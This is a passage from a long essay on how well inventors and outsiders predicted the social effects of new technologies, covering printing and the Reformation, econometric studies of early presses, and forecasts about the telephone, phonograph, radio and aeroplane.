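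Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) attributes a similar warning to a sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon, who supposedly said "We must root out printing or printing will root us out". The wording is so close to Foxe's that it may be a Protestant story about what a frightened Catholic priest would say. Without a date, we also cannot tell whether the vicar was predicting the Reformation or complaining about it.

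Francis Bacon famously wrote in 1620 that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the whole world. This was a historical judgement made about 170 years after Gutenberg, so it doesn't show foresight.

### Who came closest

The table leaves out Bacon and others who only described what they had seen.

| Person | Role | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bussi | Bishop and editor for a press | 1468 | Even the poorest can build a library | Prices fell sharply, but not that far |
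| Perotti | Archbishop and scholar | 1470–71 | Careless editors will spread errors widely | Correct, though printing also helped scholars find errors |
| Filippo | Friar and scribe | 1473–74 and later | Self-taught readers will lose respect for scholars and the Church | Largely correct about the Church in much of northern Europe |
| Rudolf | Prince-bishop | 1479 | Printing will make worship uniform | Correct in his diocese; much slower elsewhere |
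| Berthold | Archbishop | 1485 | Uneducated readers will misunderstand German scripture | Readers disagreed bitterly about its meaning after 1522 |
| Trithemius | Abbot | 1492 | Paper books will last 200 years at most | Wrong |
| Leo X | Pope | 1515 | Worse scandals may follow | The Reformation began in 1517 |
| Luther | Reformer | After 1517 | The world will end soon | Wrong |
| Foxe | Historian and former proofreader | By 1570 | Printing will destroy the papacy unless the pope abolishes it | The papacy lost much of Europe but survived |

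Berthold and Filippo, both clergymen who disliked what they foresaw, came closest to predicting the press's effects on religion, and Perotti came closest on scholarship. Each knew his subject well. All they needed to know about the machine was that it made many cheap copies, which anyone in the book trade could see by 1470. This fits the earlier point that a builder's special knowledge is less useful once a product is on sale.

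Cowen's claim is therefore too strong, because a few people had a real idea of the direction of change decades ahead. Historians dispute how much of the Reformation the press caused, but these writers described the kind of effect that most people now attribute to it. Cowen is right that they did not foresee the size or form of that effect. Before 1517, nobody in the table predicted that the western Church would split permanently or that German princes would protect a heretic.

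We also know which statements to pick out because we know what happened. A merchant who asked ten educated people about printing in 1485 would probably have heard mostly about cheap books, better learning and more piety. He would have had no good reason to believe a bad-tempered friar over the other nine.

The printers' expectations are harder to judge. Peter Schöffer, who had worked for Gutenberg and then went into business with Fust, was still printing in Mainz when Berthold issued his edict there, but he left no known comment on how the press was affecting religion.

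Gutenberg may have written a forecast of printing's effects that is now lost. A rhymed prophecy about the return of a dead emperor, possibly the earliest surviving piece of European printing from type, exists only as half of one leaf. Much of what we know about Gutenberg comes from lawsuits. The main record of his partnership with Fust is a notary's account of a civil dispute, which *On the Helmasperger Notarial Instrument* (Ogawa, 2019) translates into Japanese. Such documents record debts and broken agreements, and the court had no reason to ask Gutenberg how printing might affect the Church.

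Printers also had reasons to keep quiet. Witnesses in an earlier lawsuit, in Strasbourg, said that after one of Gutenberg's partners died, Gutenberg worried that people would see his press. They also described an attempt to take part of it apart so that nobody could tell what it was for. Later printers had less to hide about the machine, and many of their prefaces survive, but they used prefaces to praise patrons and sell books. A printer who expected his trade to divide the Church would have been unwise to say so to a bishop who bought and censored his books.

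Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they foresaw nothing. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that Schöffer expected religious trouble and, if he did, a 5% chance that he wrote it down and the page survived. Finding no such page should lower our estimate only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.5), or about 49%. Ratios may be right that a master press mechanic would have been a poor guide to the Reformation, but the surviving records cannot show it.

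## Whether the press caused what is credited to it

Berthold of Henneberg and Filippo de Strata expected cheap books to cause religious trouble, and within a few decades the western Church had split. They deserve full credit for forecasting a social effect only if the books helped cause the split, because otherwise they were partly lucky. Historians have never agreed on whether the books did. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who wrote a classic history of the printed book in 1958, thought printing was very important but called it "ridiculous" to describe the Reformation as its child.

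### Eisenstein's case for the press

Elizabeth Eisenstein made the fullest case for printing's effects in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Duffy (2000), in *The Unacknowledged Revolution*, describes the book as mainly a synthesis of other historians' work, centred on the years from 1460 to 1480, when presses went from rare to common.

Eisenstein thought printing spread texts more widely, made copies more alike and made them more likely to survive. The second of these effects is the least obvious. Suppose every scribe makes 50 new mistakes in copying a long book. After six scribes, a manuscript will contain about 300 mistakes, and a manuscript from a different chain of six will contain a different 300. A typesetter may be just as careless, but all 500 copies of his edition will have much the same 50 mistakes. A reader in Kraków can then tell a reader in Paris which line on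 which page is wrong. Eisenstein pointed to the printed list of errors as a sign of this new ability, since such a list is useful only if everyone's copy has the same errors.

In her account, this mattered to science because scholars could compare sources and build on corrections. In 1563 the sixteen-year-old Tycho Brahe compared the night sky with two sets of printed astronomical tables and found both wrong about when Jupiter would pass Saturn, one of them by about a month. Earlier astronomers had seldom owned rival tables to compare. In religion, printing made Luther's ideas much harder to suppress than those of earlier heretics. It also let scholars see how much the manuscripts of the Bible differed.

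In her preface, Eisenstein stresses that she called the press "an agent" of change and not the only one. In an early article, she had described her speculations as "possibly unfounded and certainly still shaky". She was less of a technological determinist than Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist whose *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) she identified as important to her work, according to the *Chronological Bio-bibliography of Elizabeth Eisenstein*.

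### Johns's answer

Adrian Johns, a historian of science, challenged her in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He studied mainly London in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, where readers had good reason to distrust printed books. Printers pirated one another's work, altered texts and put false names on title pages. They also corrected pages during a print run and bound uncorrected sheets with corrected ones, so no two copies of the 1623 collection of Shakespeare's plays are identical.

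Johns concluded that people had to make print reliable, because reliability was not a property of the press itself. The Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, kept a register of who had the right to print each title, and its officers searched printing houses. Readers learned which booksellers to trust. The Royal Society, an association of natural philosophers, developed its own ways of registering and vouching for discoveries.

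One of his cases concerns John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published Flamsteed's star catalogue against his wishes. Flamsteed thought the edition corrupt, and he later obtained about 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of their contents. The press had produced hundreds of nearly matching copies, but an astronomer could not judge from their similarity whether to believe the star positions in them.

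### The exchange of 2002

The two historians debated each other in the *American Historical Review* in February 2002. Eisenstein objected that Johns had shown that books in seventeenth-century London fell short of modern standards, when her claim was that printed books were more uniform than the manuscripts they replaced. She was also writing about Europe as a whole, where books and printers often crossed borders. Her objection is sound, because a London edition full of errors could still have been much better than what a scholar could get in 1440.

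Johns replied that he and Eisenstein were asking different questions. She asked how the properties of print had changed society, while he asked how print had acquired those properties. If books became uniform only because guilds, proofreaders and customers insisted on it, then historians have to explain that uniformity.

They also disagreed about the role of people. Johns thought Eisenstein's "print culture" stood outside ordinary history, as though a press would have the same effects anywhere. Eisenstein answered that her book gave a large part to the master printers, who ran workshops where scholars, craftsmen and merchants met. Johns also argued that later generations had developed the idea of a printing revolution partly to explain and justify their own times. This may help explain why the idea became popular, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

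Eisenstein ended the exchange with a three-page reply that conceded little. When she reissued the short version of her book in 2005, she added an essay defending the thesis again. The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass writes that most specialists believed Johns had finally discredited her. He thinks her argument has faults, but that the case for printing's revolutionary effects is even stronger than she proposed.

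Some of the dispute disappears once we separate whether copies match from whether readers believe them. The press did much to make copies match, as the clergy of Regensburg found with their mass books. But matching copies can all be wrong, and Johns argues persuasively that people and institutions had to give readers reasons to trust what they read.

### Comparing cities with and without presses

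Economists have studied this by comparing cities. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, examined population growth in 205 European cities that had a press by 1500. He used population because income figures are unavailable for most cities of the period. Between 1500 and 1600, cities with early presses grew about 20 percentage points more than similar cities without them, after he allowed for size, location, universities, political status and the security of property. The cities with early presses had not grown detectably faster in the century before.

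Most of this advantage belonged to ports. Dittmar suggests that merchants there gained most from printed manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping and exchange rates. The earliest known printed mathematics book, published in Treviso in 1478, addressed young men who "look forward to mercantile pursuits". It also helped to have a printer in town, because transporting a book about 360 kilometres added 20% to its price. Whoever wrote the Treviso book evidently saw a use for printing in business, but none of the churchmen who worried about the press predicted that it would help ports to grow.

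The port figures are too large to take literally. They imply that a port with a press grew to about four times the size of a similar port without one, and they come from only 45 ports, 16 of which had presses. City growth is also an imperfect measure of prosperity. More people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants, and one town's growth could have reduced another's. Economists have found no sign that printing raised the productivity of whole countries.

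Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, used similar data to study religion. He found that European cities with early presses were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600, after allowing for differences such as city size and the presence of a bishop, and for distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich. He found no clear difference in 1530, which is odd, because the press should have mattered most when Luther's ideas were new. In the raw figures, cities with presses were, if anything, less likely to become Protestant, but this is misleading because printers went to large cities and to cities with bishops, who resisted reform.

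### Why economists measure the distance to Mainz

Such adjustments can account only for recorded differences. Printers may have chosen towns where people were already unusually literate or ambitious, and such towns might have grown or changed religion without a press. To isolate the press's effect, economists look for an *instrumental variable*, something that influenced which towns got a press and affected the outcome only through the press.

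Both Dittmar and Rubin used distance from Mainz. Printers kept secret the mixture of lead, tin and antimony needed to cast good metal type, and the first known published instructions appeared only in 1540. Most early printers had trained with Gutenberg or his partners, or with someone who had, and they spread outwards from Mainz. A town near Mainz therefore had a better chance of getting a press for reasons that may have been unrelated to its prospects.

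By Dittmar's estimates, a town 500 kilometres from Mainz was about 10 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500 than a similar town 100 kilometres away, and it grew about 5% less over the next century. If presses explain the whole difference in growth, then 10 presses in every 100 towns raised average growth by about 5%, and each press must have raised its own town's growth by roughly ten times as much. Dittmar's exact calculation, which uses logarithms, gives 78 percentage points.

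| Outcome for cities with a press by 1500 | After adjusting for recorded differences | Using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth, 1500–1600 (Dittmar) | About 20 points higher | 78 points higher |
| Protestant by 1530 (Rubin) | No clear difference | 52.1 points more likely |
| Protestant by 1560 (Rubin) | 9.4 points more likely | 43.6 points more likely |
| Protestant by 1600 (Rubin) | 11.0 points more likely | 28.7 points more likely |

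The estimates in the last column are much larger, so much depends on whether the method is sound. Rubin attributes the gap to the Church's role as one of the biggest early customers for printing. Presses therefore clustered in places with strong Church influence, where reform was slow, and this hid their effect in the simpler comparison. That explanation is plausible, but the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around Dittmar's 78 points runs from about 1 to 215.

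### What could be wrong with the Mainz method

The method fails if distance from Mainz affected towns in some way other than through presses. Mainz is on the Rhine, a major trade route, and a town near it might have prospered for that reason. Dittmar checked whether towns near Mainz were already growing faster between 1400 and 1500 and found no statistically significant relationship. But his estimate of the link between distance and growth is larger for that century than for the next (−0.05 against −0.03), and it is not significant only because it is so uncertain. An earlier version of his paper, which compared towns within the same country, found the opposite pattern, also without significance. The check therefore can't rule out that towns near Mainz had an advantage before the press.

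Rubin made a similar check on his own set of cities and found that distance from Mainz did not predict growth in either century. This suggests that he was not mistaking the effects of prosperity for those of printing. But it also casts some doubt on Dittmar's larger estimate, which depends on distance predicting growth after 1500.

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, raises a more general doubt. Neighbouring towns tend to resemble each other, so almost anything that varies across a map will correlate with distance from almost any point on it. In computer simulations, Zhao made an outcome depend entirely on distance from one random place, then tested distance from another. Distance from the wrong place appeared highly significant in 92% of trials. She also reran an earlier study in which distance from Wittenberg predicted which German cities became Protestant, replacing Wittenberg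 with 25 other places. Distance from 24 of them also predicted it, and cities closer to Rome seemed more likely to become Protestant.

Zhao's replications concern Wittenberg, so they don't refute the results for Mainz. Her historical objection applies to both cities. By 1480 more than 120 cities had presses, and she doubts that distance from Mainz was still a serious obstacle by 1500. Dittmar had already tried replacing Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none of them gave a significant result. But the estimates for some of those cities are implausible, which usually means that distance from them barely predicts which cities had a press. His test supports the idea that printing spread from Mainz, but it provides little evidence on whether cities near Mainz had other advantages.

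The simpler comparisons are therefore a safer guide to the size of the effect, although they may still contain some coincidence. They suggest that a local press made a city moderately more likely to become Protestant, which gives some support to Berthold and Filippo. The Reformation cannot have caused presses that were running before 1500, so the press must have had some influence of its own, but the Reformation also influenced later printing. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, found that religious printing in everyday language rose sharply right after 1517, in Catholic cities as well as Protestant ones, and that non-religious printing followed a similar pattern. Luther's work therefore accounts for some of the German books that might otherwise be credited to the press.

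The result may not apply outside Germany either. In *Reformation and the Book*, Pettegree and Hall accept that printed books were crucial in Luther's first years as a public figure, but doubt that historians can assume the same for other countries.

### Competition among printers

A press could also have different effects in different German towns. For *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) collected records of more than 108,000 books and pamphlets from German-speaking Europe and used statistical methods to measure their religious content. According to the paper's abstract, cities with more competing printers in 1517 later produced more Protestant material. Competition made the most difference where city governments had the least legal independence from feudal lords.

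The number of firms might matter because a town needs only one printer willing to risk printing Luther to get a local edition. Suppose each printer independently has a 40% chance of being willing. The chance of a local edition is then 40% in a town with one printer and 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, in a town with three.

Towns with many printers may also have been unusually open to new ideas. To address this, Dittmar and Seabold studied what happened after printers died, because a death can create an opening for new firms and its timing is usually unrelated to local religious opinion. The method would be less convincing if many of the printers died in plagues, which could also have changed a town's religious mood. A later version, *New media and competition*, reports that the evidence from these deaths confirms the links between competition, the content of books and city outcomes. Protestant books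 were associated with changes in city institutions, and business books with population growth.

In these findings, printing mattered, as Eisenstein said, but its effects depended on how the trade was organised, as Johns would expect. Even a mechanic who understood the press perfectly could not have predicted from that knowledge how many competitors a printer in Augsburg would have.

### Printing in China, Korea and the Ottoman Empire

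China and Korea had movable type before Europe did, but neither country went through anything like the Reformation. This is evidence against technological determinism, which implies that printing should have had much the same effects everywhere. Chinese printers were using carved wooden blocks by the ninth century, and Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s. Korean monks printed a Buddhist book with metal type in 1377, about 70 years before Gutenberg.

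Historians of Chinese books now reject the conclusion, often found in popular accounts, that printing achieved little in East Asia because Chinese has thousands of characters or because officials disliked change. Carved blocks suited the script, and a publisher could store them and print a few copies whenever customers appeared, without tying up money in unsold paper. By the late sixteenth century, commercial publishers were selling large numbers of novels, medical handbooks and study guides for the civil service examinations. Printing therefore changed Chinese society, partly through an examination system with no European equivalent. In Korea, the royal court controlled much of the metal type and used it for small editions, many of them for officials. This suited a government that wanted many different books for few readers.

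Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), argues that there is very weak evidence for the usual story that the Ottoman sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 on pain of death and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. She also argues that the story owes a lot to European writers. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Istanbul in the 1490s, and Armenians and Greeks set up presses later. The first Ottoman press for Turkish books in Arabic script, run by İbrahim Müteferrika, published its first book only in 1729. He produced 17 titles and did not sell every copy. This suggests that weak demand partly explains the delay, since scribes already supplied readers with books in a form they liked.

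The three cases are good evidence against determinism, but they count less against Eisenstein. The techniques, scripts, governments and markets all differed, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. Despite these differences, rulers in China and Europe independently saw that printing could give distant readers the same words. Between 932 and 953 a government in northern China printed the Confucian classics, partly to establish an approved text, and more than 500 years later Rudolf of Scherenberg had the same idea for his breviary.

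### Which effects the machine could have revealed

If Johns is right, nobody could have predicted printing's main effects from knowledge of the press alone. A forecaster would also have needed to know how guilds would police their members, which courts would punish piracy and whether princes would obey the Church. A master printer might have known a lot about guilds, since his living depended on the rules of his trade, but he would have had no special knowledge of how princes would act.

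If Eisenstein is right, a thoughtful printer could have predicted some of the press's effects from his own work. He knew that he could print hundreds of nearly identical copies in the time a scribe needed to make one. From this he could have inferred that scholars far apart would be able to discuss the same page, and that a bishop who wanted to destroy a book would have to find hundreds of copies. But he could not have foreseen that Luther would write such a book or that the Elector of Saxony would protect him.

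Historians could test the disagreement by counting the differences between copies of texts that circulated in both manuscript and print between 1450 and 1500. Early printing mostly fell outside guild rules, so many towns had a press before anyone regulated it. Eisenstein's view implies that copies became much more alike as soon as a town's printers started work. If they became alike only after guilds or governments regulated printing, Johns would be right even about uniformity. His argument is strongest on readers' trust in printed texts, and letters and marginal notes could show when that trust began.

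The most useful evidence on the Reformation would come from cities with similar presses but different governments. Cologne, a leading printing centre in the German lands, stayed Catholic, while Strasbourg, Augsburg and Nuremberg printed on a similar scale and accepted reform. If differences in city government and Church influence explain most such contrasts, Berthold and Filippo were right mainly because they understood the Church. They would deserve more credit for foreseeing an effect of printing if, among cities with similar governments, those with a press usually accepted reform and those without one usually stayed Catholic.

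## Inventors and outsiders on the telephone, radio and aircraft

The inventors of the telephone, the phonograph, radio and the aeroplane said what they expected of their machines, and so did journalists, novelists and social scientists who had no part in building them. This lets us compare the predictions of builders and outsiders, which isn't possible for printing's effect on the Church because Gutenberg left no record of what he expected.

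### Pool's study of the telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool made the best-known comparison of this kind. He and his colleagues collected what people had written about the telephone's social effects between 1876 and the Second World War, and asked which forecasts had been good, which had gone wrong, and why. They first presented the comparison around the telephone's centenary in 1976, and Pool's book *Forecasting the Telephone* followed in 1983.

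Pool did not expect forecasters to be right most of the time. Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, recalls Pool's example of an analyst who gives three outcomes probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Pool wrote that the analyst should predict the third outcome and also predict that he will be wrong.

Elon University's published list of forecasts from the book includes predictions that the telephone would strengthen democracy, let city dwellers move out, take business from the post office, help doctors and fire brigades, reduce loneliness, spoil the art of writing and bring world peace. Some people expected it to help criminals, and others expected it to defeat them. The telephone did help doctors and fire brigades, but it did not bring world peace. Despite the forecast about the post office, American first-class mail kept growing until 2001.

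Other forecasts are hard to judge because nobody knows how lonely people would have been without telephones, or exactly how the Reformation would have gone without the press. Pool recognised this problem in a passage that American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* quotes: "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction."

He thought the best forecasters succeeded because they considered the technology and the market together, according to *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), which later applied his method to early predictions about the Internet. He found that few people had done this. Most wrote about when the telephone would be available, what people might use it for and which social goals it might serve, without asking who would pay for it. He also found that visionary forecasts stopped once telephones were common in American homes, when forecasters would have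 had the most evidence.

Outsiders did poorly in the study. The expectation that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone system's developers or experts on policing. Pool and his colleagues were more disturbed that historians, social scientists and journalists had produced so few significant forecasts or analyses of any kind. This is a problem for anyone who would rather consult a sociologist than an engineer. But the complaint is more that outsiders wrote too little than that they were wrong, and a sociologist who wrote nothing about the telephone might still have forecast its effects well if asked.

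### Bell's prospectus and Vail's plan

In May 1877 Alexander Graham Bell's partners began leasing telephones, usually in pairs, to people who wanted to talk between two fixed places, such as a shop and a warehouse. Customers had to string the wire themselves. In a prospectus he wrote in London for a British telephone company, Bell described a much larger system, which he compared to gas and water pipes. Wires from houses, shops and factories would run to a central office, where staff could connect any two of them. Other wires would later join the central offices of different cities, so that people in distant parts of the country could talk. He admitted that the plan was impracticable at the time, but advised the company to make all its present arrangements with this "grand system" in view.

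How much credit Bell deserves depends on when the prospectus was written. History of Computer Communications' *Alexander Graham Bell and Bell Telephone Co* places it in the autumn of 1877, but Pool dates it to 1878, and the published text is dated 25 March of that year. In January 1878 George Coy, a telegraph manager in New Haven, had opened the first commercial exchange, an office that connected its subscribers to one another. If the later date is right, the city network Bell predicted already existed on a small scale, although the national one did not. Another outsider, Edwin Holmes, who ran a burglar alarm business in Boston, had connected telephone lines through his office even earlier, in May 1877. Bell's assistant Thomas Watson knew about this experiment but took eight months to start work on his own switch.

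Bell's partners also had to find customers. Gardiner Hubbard, a lawyer who ran the business, had a client that leased out shoe-making machines and charged for each shoe made, and he decided to lease telephones instead of selling them. This let the company keep control of its patents and replace old equipment. He then licensed local agents, who paid for installation in return for a share of the rent. By November 1877 they had leased 3,000 telephones. Hubbard had earlier dismissed the idea of transmitting speech as a toy, so his knowledge of business became useful only after Bell proved him wrong.

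Theodore Vail, who became general manager in 1878, turned Bell's idea into company policy. He came from the Post Office, where he had helped run a national system for moving messages between cities. A senior colleague there told him he was leaving a good job for "a damned old Yankee notion". In an 1879 letter quoted by Casson, an early historian of the telephone, Vail asked a subordinate to tell the company's agents that it planned to connect cities in a "grand telephonic system".

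Many of Vail's own colleagues doubted it, so even people who knew the telephone well disagreed about its future. When the company built a line from Boston to New York, one official said, "I wouldn't take that line as a gift", according to *The Expansion of the Business*, a chapter of Casson's history. The line opened in 1884 and carried messages from the first day. By 1915 an American could telephone from one coast to the other.

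Vail was also in a position to make his forecast come true. Pool called the early expectation of cheap service for everyone a self-fulfilling prophecy. But Vail did not control all of it, since he left the company in 1887 and did not return to run it until 1907. In between, Bell's main patents expired, and independent companies brought telephones to many small towns and farms that Bell's company had neglected. By 1907 the independents had about half the telephones in the country. Bell also expected people to consider a telephone in every house indispensable. He was eventually right, but only about 35% of American households had one in 1920, and the share did not reach half until the 1940s.

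### Western Union and the messenger boys

In late 1876 or early 1877, Western Union refused to buy Bell's patents for $100,000, a decision often called the worst in American business. Its president, William Orton, supposedly asked what use the company could make of an "electrical toy". Many histories quote a committee report that ridiculed the idea, but Elon University says some people think the report is apocryphal.

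Orton knew his customers well. Western Union had more than 7,000 offices and handled nearly 20 million messages in 1876, mostly for businesses. Its executives believed that businessmen would want a written record of their agreements. The telephone of early 1877 could carry a voice about 20 miles if the speaker yelled. The company also disliked Hubbard, who had lobbied Congress to set up a competitor. Michael Wolff argued in IEEE Spectrum (1976) that what happened "wasn't so ridiculous after all".

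There is a good case for Orton's forecast, but a weaker one for his decision not to buy the patents. Hubbard was asking $100,000, less than 0.2% of Western Union's $55 million in assets. If Orton thought there was even a 2% chance that the patents would become worth $10 million, their expected value was $200,000, twice the price.

Orton's original forecast was wrong, but competition from real telephones led Western Union to change its mind within about a year. By December 1877 one of its subsidiaries was losing private telegraph lines to the telephone, so Western Union entered the telephone business with patents from Thomas Edison and Elisha Gray. It withdrew in 1879 after a legal fight. Under the settlement, which *The Holding of the Business* sets out, Bell's company bought Western Union's telephone system and agreed to pay it 20% of all telephone rentals.

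Gray's mistake is harder to excuse because he was designing a telephone himself and understood the machine about as well as anybody alive. He told his lawyer that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". A few months later, on the day Bell's patent application reached Washington, he filed a notice describing conversations between people far apart.

William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, thought in 1878 that Americans needed telephones more than the British did, because Britain had plenty of servants and messenger boys. He was thinking about costs, as Pool would have wanted, though the remark is a favorite in collections of bad predictions. A telephone is worth less where a boy will carry a note across town for a penny. In 1914 the United States had roughly one telephone for every ten people, and Britain had about one for every sixty. This gap fits Preece's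 view, but part of it came from the Post Office's efforts to protect its own telegraph business. He also failed to allow for messengers' wages rising and telephones improving.

### Conversation and concerts by wire

None of these businessmen foresaw that people would mainly want to chat. Fischer (1990) studied the history of American telephone advertising and found that promoters saw the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and expected people to use it for short practical messages. People used it to socialize despite resistance from telephone companies, which complained about frivolous calls. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, the companies did not understand what customers wanted until the 1920s.

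Vail's colleagues had decades of experience with callers by then, so lack of information can't be the whole explanation. They could hear people gossiping, but they regarded it as misuse. An outsider with no opinion about how the telephone should be used might have learned more from the same calls.

Prices affected these habits too. *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet* (Odlyzko, 2000) describes a 1905 investigation in New York which concluded that unlimited calling for a flat fee was financially unsound in large cities. Most American households kept flat-rate local calls anyway. In 1997 Americans spent about 37 minutes a day on the telephone, while the British, who had long paid for each local call, spent about 13. Anyone forecasting the telephone's effect on friendship would have needed to know how companies would charge for calls.

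Other people expected the telephone to become something like radio. Bell demonstrated it in 1876 with a recitation of Hamlet's soliloquy, and an early demonstration from Boston to New York featured "Yankee Doodle" played on an organ. The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people in slippers and dressing gowns choosing among all the day's public entertainments. In 1893 the Hungarian inventor Tivadar Puskás started a telephone newspaper in Budapest that carried news, stock prices and reports from Parliament during the day and concerts or plays in the evening. It eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers.

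Bellamy and Puskás were right that people would enjoy entertainment transmitted to their homes, but wrong that the telephone would supply it. A telephone newspaper needs a wire to every subscriber, while a radio station can add a million listeners without spending more on transmission. An investor in 1893 could not have known, even from a sound forecast of what people wanted, to wait for a cheaper technology that did not exist yet. Another reason for the failure, according to Odlyzko, is that people have always been willing to spend much more on communicating with each other than on entertainment.

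S. C. Gilfillan, who later became a sociologist of invention, avoided part of this problem in 1912 by naming two possible machines. He predicted that either talking films or pictures sent electrically with sound would become cheap enough for every home and create "the home theatre of 1930". He was right about the effect, but television didn't reach half of American homes until about 1954, about a quarter of a century later than he predicted.

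### Edison on the phonograph

Some of Puskás's subscribers had a phonograph attached to the telephone to record the news so that they could listen later. Edison had suggested joining the two machines in 1878, the year after he invented the phonograph, in an article for the *North American Review*. It was the last of ten uses he listed for the phonograph. The others were dictating letters, books for the blind, lessons in public speaking, music, family recordings (including the last words of the dying), toys and music boxes, talking clocks, the preservation of languages, and recorded lessons for schoolchildren.

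Nearly all the uses for the phonograph that Edison listed in 1878 came about in some form. Anthropologists were recording Native American languages by 1890, and recorded books for the blind became common in the 1930s. American Heritage quotes Edison as saying that the phonograph was "not of any commercial value", but whenever he said it, he plainly did not think so in 1878.

Edison's list of uses for the phonograph was much more accurate than his ranking of them. He thought dictation would be the main use and designed the machine for offices. In 1889 a San Francisco businessman put a coin-operated phonograph in a saloon, and customers paid to hear music. Similar machines soon earned good money in other cities, while many offices did without phonographs because they were less reliable than stenographers. Edison had to learn from other people's customers which use mattered most.

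Edison also said little about how recordings might change musical life. In 1906, the composer and bandleader John Philip Sousa warned that recorded music would discourage children from practising instruments and reduce amateur playing. American piano production peaked in 1909 and later fell far, although cars and radio were also competing for people's money and evenings. Sousa had a motive to complain, because record companies were not then paying composers for the use of their work. Still, he knew why families bought pianos, and unlike Edison's list, his warning was a forecast about society.

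### Radio's inventors and the mass audience

Guglielmo Marconi, who developed the first successful radio system, wanted it to carry private messages where nobody could run a wire, especially between ships and the shore. He expected his customers to be shipping companies, navies and newspapers. Rosenberg calls this the precise opposite of the market that developed, because Marconi did not think of radio as a way to address a large audience. Marconi considered it a defect that any stranger with a receiver could listen.

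Marconi was right about his early customers, and radio at sea saved many lives. He was worse at forecasting social effects, telling an interviewer in 1912 that wireless would make war impossible by making it ridiculous.

John J. Carty, the American telephone engineer, forecast both the telephone's technical development and its social effects. In 1891, before the public had seen a radio of any kind, he called telephony without wires "one of the interesting possibilities". By 1915, when his employer had an enormous investment in wires, he thought the wireless telephone would mainly serve places that wires could not reach. That forecast held up fairly well for the next half-century, but not in the age of mobile phones. He also predicted a world telephone system that would require a common language and join all peoples in one brotherhood, but no such brotherhood has followed.

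Some builders did foresee broadcasting. The American inventor Lee de Forest transmitted singers from the Metropolitan Opera in January 1910, when only a few people had receivers, though in 1926 he dismissed television as a commercial impossibility. Around 1916 David Sarnoff, who had risen from office boy to radio operator to manager at the American Marconi company, proposed a "radio music box" that would be as ordinary in a home as a piano or a phonograph. Historians disagree about the date and contents of the original memo, but in the version he sent to his superiors in January 1920, he estimated that the company could sell a million sets at $75 each, or $75 million worth, in three years. Its successor, RCA, sold about $83.5 million worth between 1922 and 1924.

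Sarnoff's forecast had a price, a quantity and a period, so it could be checked, and it was accurate to within about 10%. It is also the best example in this group of what Pool recommended, because Sarnoff knew from his own work what a receiver could do and compared it with things that families were already buying. But he was forecasting sales and uses, and his figures would not have helped a reader foresee how politicians would use radio in the 1930s.

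### The Wrights, Wells and the air

The aeroplane offers the clearest comparison between builders and an outsider. In *Anticipations* (1901), H. G. Wells, a novelist trained in biology, thought a successful aeroplane would appear long before 2000 and "very probably before 1950". Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901, after a disappointing season of glider tests, he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. The builder and the novelist made much the same forecast about capability, and both were far too cautious, since the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

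Wells and the Wright brothers both expected aircraft to be used for scouting, but they differed over how this would affect war. Wells expected armies to fight for control of the air, because the winner could see everything the enemy did and the loser would be fighting blind. The Wrights mentioned scouting when they offered their machine to the American government in 1905, but according to a letter Orville wrote in 1917, they had believed the machine would make further wars practically impossible. If both sides could see every troop movement, no government could win by surprise, and none would start a war it could win only by wearing out an equal opponent.

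The first half of Orville's reasoning was good. In September 1914 airmen helped the French and British notice the German army's change of direction before the Battle of the Marne, and the war did become one of exhaustion. But he was wrong about governments, which went to war expecting to win quickly and, once it had started, preferred exhaustion to defeat. Orville was writing from memory in the middle of the war, so he may have made the brothers' earlier thinking seem clearer than it was. He mentioned that a French peace society had given them medals, which suggests that some outsiders shared their hope.

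Wells's best forecasts were about cities. He argued that a city's size depends on how far people can travel to work, and that they will accept about an hour each way. People who walk at four miles an hour can live up to four miles from the centre, which gives a city of about 50 square miles. At 30 miles an hour, the radius is 30 miles and the area is more than 2,800 square miles. He expected trains and motor vehicles to spread London's better-off workers over much of southern England by 2000, and the inhabitants of New York and Philadelphia over the area between Washington and Albany. He also predicted special roads for motor traffic, with separate lanes for each direction.

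Wells forecast a social effect and gave both a date and a mechanism. He did so when few people owned cars, about 50 years before the great age of suburbs. He needed to know only that vehicles would become faster and affordable. He based the rest on what he knew about land, rents and people's patience from living near London.

His other forecasts were uneven. He could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking, but German submarines nearly cut off Britain's food supply in 1917. He doubted that flying would ever seriously change transport. He expected a scientifically educated elite to take over from politicians and form a world state, a forecast based more on what he wanted than on his evidence.

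### Ogburn's family aeroplane

William Ogburn, a leading American sociologist of technology, approached the question more systematically in his 1946 book *The Social Effects of Aviation*, which he wrote with help from Gilfillan. It considered the possible effects of aircraft over the rest of the century. Another sociologist, Daniel Bell, in a criticism reproduced in Caslon Analytics' *Forecasting*, counted 21 areas of life in the book, including religion, crime and farming. Ogburn began with population and said that aviation would probably have the effect of "reducing the number of births slightly". He reasoned that families had put off having children to afford a car, and that some would do the same to afford an aircraft.

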